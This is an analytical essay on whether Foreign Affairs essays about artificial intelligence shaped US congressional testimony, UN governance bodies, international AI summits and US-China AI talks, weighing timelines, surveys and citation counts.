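# The influence of Foreign Affairs essays on AI policy and foreign-policy thinking

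## The magazine, its AI essays and what would count as influence

Foreign Affairs is an American magazine on international relations. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York-based membership organisation and think tank, founded it in 1922 and still publishes it. It appears every two months in print and daily online. Former secretaries of state, professors and company executives write for it. Its intended readers are largely the foreign-policy elite, meaning serving and former officials, legislators and their staff, and the experts, scholars and executives who advise them.

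Since 2023, Foreign Affairs has run a string of essays on artificial intelligence. Some propose international bodies to govern the technology, some propose talks with China, and some treat AI mainly as a contest that the United States has to win. It is unclear whether any of them changed what officials thought and did. The magazine has a strong reputation for influence, but reputation is weak evidence, and there is little data on how people in government use it.

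### Who reads Foreign Affairs

By its own count in 2021, Foreign Affairs had 303,000 print readers and 1.2 million website visitors a month. Those totals include students and members of the public as well as officials. Evidence that officials follow the magazine usually comes from insiders. Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, said in 1996 that virtually everyone he knew in the government's foreign-policy and security offices paid attention to it.

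The Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs Again Ranked Most Influential of All Media*, an announcement from about 2006, reports that US opinion leaders ranked the magazine first in influence, ahead of the New York Times and the Economist. The ranking came from the market research firm Erdos & Morgan, whose survey covers a population of 483,000 "thought leaders". The announcement omits how many of them replied. The same study had ranked the magazine fifth in 2002–03. The announcement also reports that advertising grew from 216 pages in 2001 to 363 in 2005. It is marketing material, so although the ranking may be right, it is weak evidence of the magazine's influence.

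Better evidence comes from three academic surveys of senior US officials, all connected with the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. None of them asked whether people read Foreign Affairs in general, but the first came closest. For *2011 Policymaker Survey*, Avey and Desch (2013) tried to contact 915 people who had held national-security posts under George H.W. Bush, Bill Clinton or George W. Bush, and 234 completed the questionnaire. Some questions were about the "clash of civilizations", the political scientist Samuel Huntington's thesis that culture would be the main source of future conflict, which he set out in Foreign Affairs in 1993. Ninety percent knew the thesis. Of the 202 who said how they had learned of it, 64% had read the magazine article and 39% had read Huntington's later book. About 130 people, more than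 half of the 234 respondents, had therefore read the article.

Reach did not translate neatly into influence. Only 32% said the thesis influenced their own work, and 37% were at least somewhat confident that it was accurate. Asked for an example of research that was no use to policymakers, four respondents named Huntington's thesis. Yet when Avey and Desch asked which scholars had most influenced US foreign policy over the previous 20 years, 39% of those who answered listed Huntington, second only to Joseph Nye. So officials were readier to see influence on policy at large than on themselves. They may have been flattering themselves, or overrating a famous name, and either way their own reports of influence need some caution. (Three later authors of AI essays also turn up in the answers: Henry Kissinger with 34%, Graham Allison with 4% and Ian Bremmer with a single vote.)

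The two later surveys asked about types of source and named no magazine. TRIP (2018) received responses from 625 officials between November 2017 and January 2018. Of these, 35.5% called articles in policy journals "very important" in their work, compared with 42.4% for think-tank reports, 62.9% for newspapers and magazines, and 69.5% for classified reports. Foreign Affairs could fit under either policy journals or magazines, so neither figure measures its readership. Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023), in *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, let officials choose up to three main sources on international events. Magazines were among the choices of 31%, while 48% chose internet news sites and 36% chose professional contacts. Only 291 of the 3,579 people they approached (about 8%) answered any questions, and officials who reply to professors may well read more than those who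 don't. The survey closed on 17 January 2023, before any of the AI essays discussed below came out.

### The "X" article

People who credit the magazine with power over policy usually point to George Kennan, a US diplomat. In July 1947 he published "The Sources of Soviet Conduct" in Foreign Affairs under the signature "X", arguing that the United States should patiently contain Soviet expansion. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Kennan's "X" Plus Fifty* (1997) calls it the most influential essay in the history of US diplomacy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *George Kennan and the Long Telegram* quotes an official CFR history that credits the article with affecting policy in at least seven presidential administrations. The article has also become a standard of comparison in arguments about AI. In *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, the journalist Robert Wright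 (2023) called for a change in foreign policy as large as the one Kennan's article ushered in, this time towards engagement with China.

Even this case is disputed. The historian C. Ben Wright, in *Mr. "X" and Containment*, counts the article among the most controversial documents of the Cold War. President Truman had promised aid to threatened countries in March 1947, four months before the article appeared. Kennan had already made much the same argument to the government in a classified telegram of February 1946, which officials across Washington had read. He thought the Truman administration made containment more military than he had intended.

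### The AI essays

Four of the essays that matter most here date from 2023: Eric Schmidt's "Innovation Power"; Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding's "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess"; Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman's "The AI Power Paradox"; and Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's "The Path to AI Arms Control", which makes the case for arms control. Three later ones are Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre's "The Real AI Race", Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins's "The AI Grand Bargain", and Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman's "Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence".

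| Authors | Positions at the time | Date | Central proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | Former Google chief executive; chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy foundation | March/April 2023 | Invest in America's capacity to invent and adopt technology, so as to outcompete China |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding | Director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and OpenAI board member; venture investor; political scientist | June 2023 | Regulate AI at home without fear that China will race ahead |
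| Bremmer and Suleyman | President of Eurasia Group, a political-risk firm; chief executive of Inflection AI | September/October 2023 | Create international bodies for AI that include the technology companies |
| Kissinger and Allison | Former US secretary of state; Harvard professor | 13 October 2023 | Open US-China talks on limiting the dangers of AI |
| Kahl and Mitre | Stanford scholar and former Pentagon policy chief; researcher at RAND, a think tank | July 2025 | Compete with China on the spread and use of AI as well as on invention |
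| Buchanan and Collins | Both former White House technology officials | November/December 2025 | Strike a deal in which government supports AI companies and they serve national security |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Former US national security adviser; law student | Early 2026 | Plan for several possible AI futures instead of betting on one |

Former Biden administration officials helped write all three of the later essays after Donald Trump had returned to the White House. This makes the essays' influence harder to judge, because people who have just left office often write to defend policies they ran.

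### How an essay could matter

The least common route to influence is probably the most direct one, in which an official reads an essay and acts on it. In the Stimson Center's *Scholarly Research & Policy Relevance*, an editor of the journal International Security argues that officials rarely, if ever, read a journal article and then quickly adopt the policy it recommends. The editor gives more weight to a slower route, in which future officials read articles as students and carry the ideas into government years later. If the AI essays influence policy this way, most of their effect is still to come.

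A second possibility is that the authors talk to leaders in private, and the essay is only the public part of a campaign. Kennan's article itself grew out of a private talk at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in January 1947, after a member of the audience urged the magazine to print the argument. CFR still provides this kind of access. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists nineteen events with serving Trump administration officials and says that CFR fellows briefed lawmakers on what AI means for national security. It also describes a task force on economic security that briefed nearly thirty members of Congress, after which several of its recommendations went into draft bills. If that account is right, CFR can get proposals into legislation through reports and briefings, without a magazine essay. Where an author both published an essay and met with leaders, the essay may therefore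 deserve little of the credit.

Authors can also take office. John Foster Dulles wrote for the first issue in 1922 but did not become secretary of state until 1953, which shows how loose the link between an essay and an appointment can be. An appointment lets a person with known views act on them, but the president may have chosen that person for reasons unrelated to anything they published. With the AI essays, people have so far mostly moved from government to the magazine.

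Finally, other media and events can repeat an essay's ideas to people who never opened the magazine. CFR, which publishes Foreign Affairs, does some of this itself. In 2023 it held a meeting under the same title as Bremmer and Suleyman's essay, with both of them and Toner as speakers and about 350 people watching online. In the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Power Paradox*, CFR's president, Michael Froman, credits the three with "terrific, groundbreaking articles in our very own Foreign Affairs". When Toner later mentioned hers, he joked, "Free advertising for Foreign Affairs." The conversation covered European regulation, the Biden administration's voluntary commitments from AI companies and the quality of Chinese language models. The event gave the authors a bigger audience, but CFR was praising essays it had published itself, which doesn't show that they persuaded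 anyone outside the organisation.

Outsiders repeating an essay's ideas would be stronger evidence of influence. In a president's message reviewing its work around the 2024 election, the Council on Foreign Relations says that media mentions of its scholars and of Foreign Affairs content "rose significantly". But a mention can be hostile or made only in passing.

### Four tests of influence

People who claim that an essay was influential tend to treat discussion of it as evidence that it changed policy. Four tests, ordered from weakest to strongest, help to distinguish the two.

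1. **Citation.** Somebody in or near government mentions the essay. This shows that they know of it.
2. **Use in an argument.** Somebody relies on the essay's facts or reasoning to support a position, so that the argument would be weaker without it.
3. **Uptake.** A government or international body does what the essay proposed, whether or not the essay caused it.
4. **Difference made.** The uptake would not have happened, or would have come later or in another form, without the essay.

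An essay can pass one test without passing those below it on the list. Robert Wright's piece cites Kennan's article as a measure of scale but recommends engagement rather than Kennan's containment. Uptake is also possible without citation, since officials do not footnote their decisions, and several people can have the same idea.

The fourth test matters most and is the hardest to apply. CFR's announcement of about 2006 credits an article by Andrew Krepinevich, the head of a defence think tank, with helping to drive changes in US policy in Iraq. Krepinevich had argued for classic counterinsurgency, and the United States later moved towards protecting the civilian population, so there is a fair case for uptake. But Avey and Desch asked officials where they had learned about population-centred counterinsurgency, and of the 156 who answered, 82% had read about it in opinion pieces, 72% had heard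 of it from colleagues, 45% had read the military's own field manual and 40% had read books on it. With so many sources, it is very hard to tell what one article added.

We can't observe what would have happened without the essay, so the fourth test depends on indirect evidence. The order of events is the most useful. If a government was already drafting the policy when the essay came out, the essay did not start it. Officials' accounts of why they acted also help, and so do unusual details. If an official document repeats a feature that only the essay had proposed, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

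### Three views of the AI essays

If the first view is right and the essays shaped policy, their proposals should appear in official plans only after publication, officials should name the essays or their authors when explaining decisions, and the policy should keep some distinctive detail from the essays. A new institution that resembles one proposed in an essay would be weak evidence, because many people have proposed international AI bodies.

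The second view is that the essays followed policy already in motion. If so, speeches, drafts and negotiations containing the same ideas should be older than the essays. The essays should also be cited often, because officials like to have respected outsiders on their side, and this makes the second view easy to confuse with the first. In the TRIP survey of 2017–18, about 80% of those who answered thought it very or somewhat important to seek out academic research to provide external support for a policy. The question was about academic work, but a well-known name in Foreign Affairs could serve the same purpose. An essay used this way may still help a policy survive its critics, which is a real effect, though a smaller one than starting the policy.

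The third view holds that the essays mainly amplified industry voices and race framing, the habit of describing AI as a contest between the United States and China that one side must win. On this view, the essays could have mattered even if all their specific proposals failed. The supporting evidence would be executives gaining standing as advisers on how to govern their own products, and officials adopting the language of a race while ignoring the recommendations. But executives had many other platforms, talk of a race is older than the essays, and the magazine has also published people who doubt it. Toner told the CFR meeting that her first piece for Foreign Affairs, in 2018, had questioned the investor Kai-Fu Lee's assessments of how China compared with the United States in AI. The third view therefore needs evidence that the magazine gave executives and the race idea a respectability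 in foreign-policy circles that they would otherwise have lacked.

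## How the essays were used in Congress, at the UN and at AI summits

The best-documented case of a Foreign Affairs essay on AI reaching Congress is "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", which Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published on 2 June 2023. Six months later, two China specialists cited the essay in a written statement to the Senate because they disagreed with it.

### The essay and its critics in the Senate

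Toner, Xiao and Ding were replying to a common argument against regulating AI, that domestic rules would let China take the lead. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had made a version of this argument at a Senate hearing that May. They thought the fear was overblown. Chinese researchers had told them that China's large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT) were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Chinese labs also depended on foreign research and hardware. In a survey of Chinese LLMs, they found 17 that used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three that used Chinese-made chips. Beijing's rules were also already stricter than anything in the United States. A draft from April 2023 would have required developers to verify that their training data was true.

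The authors doubted that new rules would slow American companies, and argued that even if they did, China was in no position to pull ahead. They asked Congress to pass a law enforcing the main principles of two existing federal frameworks, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a risk-management guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang wrote the reply for the AI Insight Forum of 6 December 2023, one of the closed meetings that Senate leaders held with invited experts that year. They had managed the collection of Chinese scientific material for the CIA and, like Toner, worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios* (Hannas and Chang, 2023), they told senators that "respected colleagues" had "reasonably" argued that the United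 States was far enough ahead to slow down temporarily for safety.

That summary slightly distorts the essay. Toner, Xiao and Ding argued for regulation and never proposed slowing down. They did write that Chinese progress would probably slow if innovation slowed elsewhere, from which a reader could easily infer that America has time to spare.

Hannas and Chang gave four reasons not to count on the lead:

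- China was following quickly. A CSET study from 2022 had found ten major Chinese efforts to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks) through large language models.
- China did not need the best models to win, because it excelled at turning other people's inventions into applications.
- It could acquire what it lacked from abroad, by legal means or by theft.
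- It was funding other routes to general intelligence, including systems that learn from small amounts of data, and few people in the West were watching them.

To support the first point, Hannas and Chang quoted a study by Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao from earlier in 2023, which found that the performance of top Chinese models was "not far behind the state of the art" in the West. But Ding and Xiao later wrote in the essay, with Toner, that China trailed by "years, not months". The longer estimate rested partly on private conversations, so readers could not check it.

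Hannas and Chang wanted the government to set up a national centre to track rivals' AI progress through public sources. By their estimate, China has about 100,000 people monitoring foreign science and technology, while the United States probably has fewer than 100 analysts with the language skills to do the same for China. Without better information, they argued, nobody could say how fast was too fast. Hannas had already proposed such a centre in a CSET paper of September 2020, almost three years before the essay came out, so the essay gave the two of them an occasion to argue for a policy they already held.

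This is evidence that the essay was part of the debate, because people rarely use a short statement to the Senate to address an argument they expect nobody there to know or find appealing. But the essay passes only the weakest of the four tests, citation. Hannas and Chang accepted it as reasonable and then explained why senators should not rely on it, and their own argument doesn't depend on the citation. They also didn't need the magazine to learn what Toner thought, since she worked at the same centre.

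### The authors cite themselves

Two of the essay's authors also cited it in testimony to Congress. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) quoted two full paragraphs of it to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023. He cited it again to support his first recommendation, to avoid overhyping China. The idea that American regulation would let China race ahead did "not hold water", he wrote. A year later, in *Oversight of AI*, Toner (2024) ended her testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with a note on China and referred senators to the essay for more.

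Ding and Toner both used their essay to support a position, which is the second test. But citing their own work shows only that they still agreed with it. Whether the essay helped to get them invited matters more, and there is little sign that it did. Most of Ding's testimony came from an academic article on how countries spread new technology through their economies. Toner had recently left the board of OpenAI when she spoke at a hearing on "Insiders' Perspectives".

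Evidence that the essays' ideas were adopted is even harder to find. In *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan (2026) described regulation and policy on AI risks as "largely underdeveloped" and mostly in the hands of companies. Chan also put top Chinese models "several months or more" behind American ones, so the essay's estimate that they were years behind no longer holds.

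### A small count of later testimony

One way to look for wider use is to count the references to Foreign Affairs essays on AI in recent testimony, including those in notes and links. The six statements below are public, so anyone can repeat the count.

Three of them come from one Senate hearing in December 2025. Tarun Chhabra's is titled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), and James Mulvenon's and Gregory Allen's are both titled *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). The others are Chan's statement, Matt Pottinger's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) and David Feith's *AI and the American Dream* (2026).

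| Witness | Affiliation | Committee and date | References given | Foreign Affairs essays on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chhabra | Anthropic, an AI company | Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee, 2 December 2025 | 19 notes | 0 |
| Mulvenon | Pamir Consulting | Same hearing | None | 0 |
| Allen | Center for Strategic and International Studies | Same hearing | 39 notes | 0 |
| Pottinger | Foundation for Defense of Democracies | House Foreign Affairs, 14 January 2026 | Links in the text | 0 |
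| Chan | Brookings Institution | House select committee on China, 16 April 2026 | Links in the text | 0 |
| Feith | Hudson Institute | Senate Banking, 11 June 2026 | 10 notes | 0 |

Adding two more witnesses from the same hearings doesn't change the result, since neither mentioned an essay from the magazine. Chris Miller (2025), who appeared with Allen, gave twelve notes, and Jon Finer (2026), who appeared with Pottinger, gave none. Repeating the count with a text search can produce false hits. One of Chhabra's notes contains "foreignaffairs" only in the web address of the House committee, and Chan links to American Affairs, a different magazine.

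Eight statements cannot represent all testimony on AI. If a quarter of all such statements cited one of these essays, a random sample of eight would still contain no citation about one time in ten. This sample is also far from random, because all eight statements come from four hearings about competition with China, where most witnesses focused on computer chips and export controls. Written statements also leave out witnesses' answers to questions.

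These witnesses relied mainly on news reports, government documents, technical estimates and remarks by Chinese officials and executives. To support their arguments, Pottinger and Feith both cited a December 2025 article by Chris McGuire, a former US official, which forecast that by 2027 the best American AI chips could be 17 times as powerful as those of the Chinese company Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) published the article on its website, and Pottinger quoted it to the House within a month. The CFR work used in these hearings was therefore a technical analysis and not a magazine essay, which fits the earlier survey in which more officials rated think-tank reports "very important" than articles in policy journals.

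An essay can also influence people who never cite it. Chhabra told senators that the United States had to compete over the spread and use of AI as well as over the most advanced models, and Chan thought the winner would be whoever turned AI into broad economic and social gains. Both arguments resemble Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre's "The Real AI Race", which Foreign Affairs had published in July 2025. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, however, because there were many other possible sources. Ding had made much the same case to the Senate Intelligence Committee almost two years before the essay appeared, and Chinese government plans had long stressed adoption.

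### What "The AI Power Paradox" proposed

Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman aimed "The AI Power Paradox", published online on 16 August 2023, at international institutions more than at Congress. They argued that AI was moving too fast for normal rule-making and that a few companies, not governments, controlled it. They proposed "technoprudentialism", a term adapted from "macroprudential" policy, in which financial authorities watch for risks to the whole system instead of to single banks. New AI bodies would similarly look for risks to global stability while trying not to stifle innovation.

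Five principles were supposed to guide these bodies:

- **Precautionary:** prevent serious harm in advance, and make developers prove that their systems are safe.
- **Agile:** change the rules as the technology changes.
- **Inclusive:** bring in companies, scientists, unions and civil society as well as states.
- **Impermeable:** cover every country and every stage of production, because one dangerous model could do harm anywhere.
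- **Targeted:** use different tools for different risks.

They then proposed at least three international arrangements. A scientific body would assess the state and risks of AI for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The United States and China would agree on guardrails to prevent an arms race. A third party would police these guardrails, and inspection methods from arms control would be adapted for chips and data centres. A "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board that coordinates the world's financial regulators, would respond to AI emergencies. If somebody put an extremely dangerous model online, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

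Many people wanted an IPCC for AI, but two of Bremmer and Suleyman's other proposals were far more unusual. One was a board with the power to remove models from the internet. The other was for companies to be parties to international summits and sign any agreement on AI, although states would keep a final veto. These two proposals and the word "technoprudential" are therefore the signs of the essay's influence to look for in official documents.

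In late 2023 Foreign Affairs printed a letter complaining that Bremmer and Suleyman's essay ignored years of earlier policy work. The complaint is largely fair. Bremmer and Suleyman did mention the European Union's AI Act, the G7's talks on AI and a call by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, for a global AI watchdog. But they described regulation so far as being in its infancy and recommended "starting from scratch". They left out the AI principles that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 and the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. Leaving these out makes the ideas they share with the essay look newer than they were, which matters when judging the essay's influence.

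There is one possible echo in Congress. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that the most advanced models used five billion times the computing power of those from a decade earlier. Three months later Senator Ben Cardin opened a hearing by saying that advanced models were "5 billion times more powerful than just a decade ago", according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024). The figure is specific enough to suggest that he took it from the essay, but he named no source and may have found it elsewhere. At most, he repeated the figure without the essay's proposals. He also changed its meaning, since a model trained with five billion times the computing power is not five billion times as capable.

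### The UN's panel and dialogue

At the UN, the order of events suggests that the essay followed policy already in motion. Guterres announced plans for the UN advisory body in July 2023, a month before the essay appeared. That December the body published an interim report that listed tasks for international governance, from regular scientific assessment to binding rules, but left most questions about institutions for later. In September 2024 its final report, "Governing AI for Humanity", made recommendations including an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, both of which the General Assembly created in August 2025.

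The panel does much of what Bremmer and Suleyman proposed for their scientific body, so that part of their plan was taken up. The rest of their plan is less like what the UN created. The dialogue lets governments and others compare policies, but not order a dangerous model offline. The UN also limited the panel and the dialogue to non-military uses of AI, so neither can do much about a military arms race between the United States and China.

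Even the panel would probably have come about without the essay. France and Canada had proposed an international panel on AI, modeled on the IPCC, in 2018. By 2023, climate science was an obvious comparison for UN officials to make, because the UN had helped create the IPCC.

The essay's influence is also hard to separate from Bremmer's own. He joined the advisory body in October 2023, two months after the essay appeared, as one of nearly forty members, and could argue for his ideas in person over many months. If the body's reports borrowed a distinctive phrase or proposal from the essay, that would be good evidence that Bremmer had influenced them, but he could have done so without writing for Foreign Affairs. The essay would deserve credit only if it had helped to get him appointed or had persuaded other members before he spoke. The first is hard to assume, because he was already a well-known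 political analyst with a large audience.

### The AI summits

The international AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Governments there backed a scientific report on advanced AI, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work. The report was another version of the fact-finding that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted, but Britain had announced the summit in June, before their essay came out.

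The essay's proposal that companies sign international agreements is more useful to look for because it was less common. Company executives attended the Bletchley summit, but only governments signed the declaration. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a separate set of safety commitments. This was closer to what the essay recommended, though the companies made their own promises rather than joining an agreement between states.

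In July 2023 seven AI developers, including Suleyman's company Inflection AI, made voluntary safety pledges to the Biden administration. Bremmer and Suleyman's essay, published a month later, described the pledges as welcome but insufficient. At Cardin's hearing that November, Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said that the G7's new code of conduct for AI developers "draws heavily from the voluntary commitments", according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's record. Those commitments predated the essay, so if Suleyman influenced the code, it was probably as the head of a company that had signed them.

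## Did an essay help bring about US-China AI talks?

In "The Path to AI Arms Control", published on 13 October 2023, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison urged Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss AI face to face around that November's Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. On 15 November the two presidents met near the city and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of AI. None of the magazine's other well-known AI essays made a proposal that a later event matched so closely, so this essay is the best candidate for real influence.

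The essay matches what followed less closely than it first appears to. The United States and China have since agreed on two fairly concrete things, human control over nuclear weapons and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Kissinger and Allison proposed neither. Both governments also had reasons and ways to talk before the essay came out.

### The argument from nuclear history

Kissinger and Allison wanted to know how bitter rivals had managed to limit nuclear weapons. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch presented the most ambitious plan to the UN, under which an international authority would own all atomic weapons, but the Soviet representative rejected it. Narrower agreements came later, when each side saw some benefit to itself. The superpowers agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, limited missile defences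 and worked to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They even told each other about the security systems that kept their own weapons away from rogue actors.

Kissinger and Allison concluded that the countries with the most advanced AI should start with their shared interests. They dismissed Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI and the psychologist Gary Marcus's idea of a global governing body. They thought all three proposals repeated failures of the nuclear era by asking leading states to subordinate their sovereignty.

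They conceded three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Companies are leading the development of AI, whereas governments led that of the bomb. AI is digital, so inspectors can't count it as they counted missiles. It also advances too quickly for negotiations that last decades.

The second and most damaging concession is that the superpowers accepted limits where each could check what the other was doing. Kissinger and Allison never explained how anyone would check a limit on AI. Their proposals for conversation, study and domestic rules mostly avoid the problem. Despite the essay's title, they did not name a single AI capability that either country should give up.

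### Five proposals and their outcomes

| Proposal | What happened | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi discuss AI in person around the November 2023 summit | They met on 15 November 2023 and agreed to government talks on AI risks | Officials were already preparing a meeting |
| A joint advisory group of scientists informs the leaders' next discussions | The governments announced no such group, though unofficial expert talks continued | Track II talks on AI began in about 2019 |
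| The president and Congress set up a nonpartisan national commission | Biden and Congress did not create one | Members of Congress had introduced a bill for an AI commission in June 2023 |
| Companies must stress-test new models for extreme risks before release | Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made developers of the largest models report safety-test results; Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 | The White House said in July 2023 that it was drafting the order |
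| Governments create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | No such agency exists | OpenAI's leaders had suggested one in May 2023 |

So the first proposal came about almost as written, and the fourth did in part. The fourth is weak evidence of the essay's influence, because Biden signed the order only 17 days after the essay appeared, which is too little time to draft an order of that length. The order was also weaker than what Kissinger and Allison wanted, since it required companies to report test results but not to pass any tests.

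The IAEA proposal fits awkwardly with the rest of the essay, because its authors had just dismissed Marcus's global body. They could reply that the IAEA inspects nuclear sites without owning anybody's weapons, and that they wanted an AI version only in the longer run. The Trump administration has ruled out anything of the kind. After the US-China agreement of September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not drift towards "global governance", as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported. Kratsios also rejected "a globalist scheme of control". (The UN's new panel and dialogue on AI have no inspectors.)

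### The official talks under Biden

The talks that Biden and Xi promised in California took place once during Biden's presidency, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They ended without a joint statement or a date for a second meeting. American officials wanted to discuss technical risks, and they complained about China's misuse of AI. Chinese officials complained about American "restrictions and pressure", which mainly meant the export controls on advanced chips.

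The delegations were also mismatched. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, led the American side with a technology envoy from the State Department. A foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side. This suggests that Beijing saw the meeting as part of general diplomacy, while Washington saw it as a discussion between specialists.

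The one substantive result came six months later, on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short and had no means of enforcement, but it was the first time the two leaders had agreed on any limit to the use of AI.

### The revival under Trump

More than two years passed between the Geneva talks on AI and the next official ones. When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two countries agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

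The dialogue planned for September took place on the 20th, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York and discussed trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Four days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva, outside that mechanism. The mechanism was an odd venue for arms control, since the lead officials on both sides were responsible for the economy.

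Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, and said both sides had agreed on the term. The Chinese government's English text, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be for either side to use the channel, or what each would tell the other.

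The next session was due in November. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the session was still pending a week later and that neither government had said who would staff the channel. It is unclear whether officials held the session separately or treated the leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 19 November as a substitute.

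Bessent told CNBC after the summit that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. How far beyond is unclear, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military operations. A drone that picks its own target might violate the first version but not the second.

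On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration in which they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but made no commitment on AI, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific meeting, Xi called for the US and China to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

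### The case that the essay mattered

The obvious argument that the essay helped is its timing. Kissinger and Allison proposed that Biden and Xi discuss AI in San Francisco in November 2023, and the two leaders did. They also asked each leader to explain what he was doing about catastrophic risks, which is close to the purpose of the government talks.

Kissinger and Allison's standing strengthens the case that their essay helped bring about the talks. Few Americans had better access in Beijing than Kissinger, whom Xi had received there in July 2023. Allison met Xi in March 2024 with a group of American executives and scholars. In Washington, Kissinger's name could protect Biden from the charge that talking to China was naive, because Kissinger had spent decades negotiating over nuclear weapons and had served two Republican presidents. A White House that already wanted talks may well have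 found the essay useful for this reason.

Bessent's later plan to share methods for testing AI models also resembles a Cold War practice they had praised, in which the superpowers explained their safeguards to each other. But exchanging safety practices is such a common form of cooperation that the similarity is only weak evidence that the essay influenced the plan.

No one who took part in the talks seems to have said publicly that the essay changed a decision. Such an account from a negotiator on either side would be good evidence of the essay's influence.

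### The case that the talks were coming anyway

American and Chinese officials spent much of 2023 preparing for Biden and Xi to meet, and by October AI was an obvious topic. Britain had invited China to the AI summit at Bletchley Park. On 18 October, five days after the essay appeared, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which must have been in preparation for more than five days. The essay, published a month before Biden and Xi met, could have moved AI up their agenda, but it is unlikely to be the reason AI was on it.

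Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has said that the nuclear statement took more than a year to negotiate. This is often good evidence against an essay's influence, but here the dates don't settle the matter. A year before the Lima statement was mid-November 2023, a month after the essay, so "more than a year" could mean that negotiations began before the essay or shortly after it. The content is more telling. Kissinger and Allison did not propose a rule on human control of nuclear weapons, whereas the Biden administration had adopted one for American forces in 2022. The statement looks like an attempt to get China to accept an existing American policy. (Sullivan is describing his own achievement, and may have some interest in making it sound hard.)

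Unofficial contacts began even earlier. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing started Track II talks on AI and security in 2019. At the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants worked on a way to sort AI risks into tiers and on what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In separate talks, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, the Financial Times later reported.

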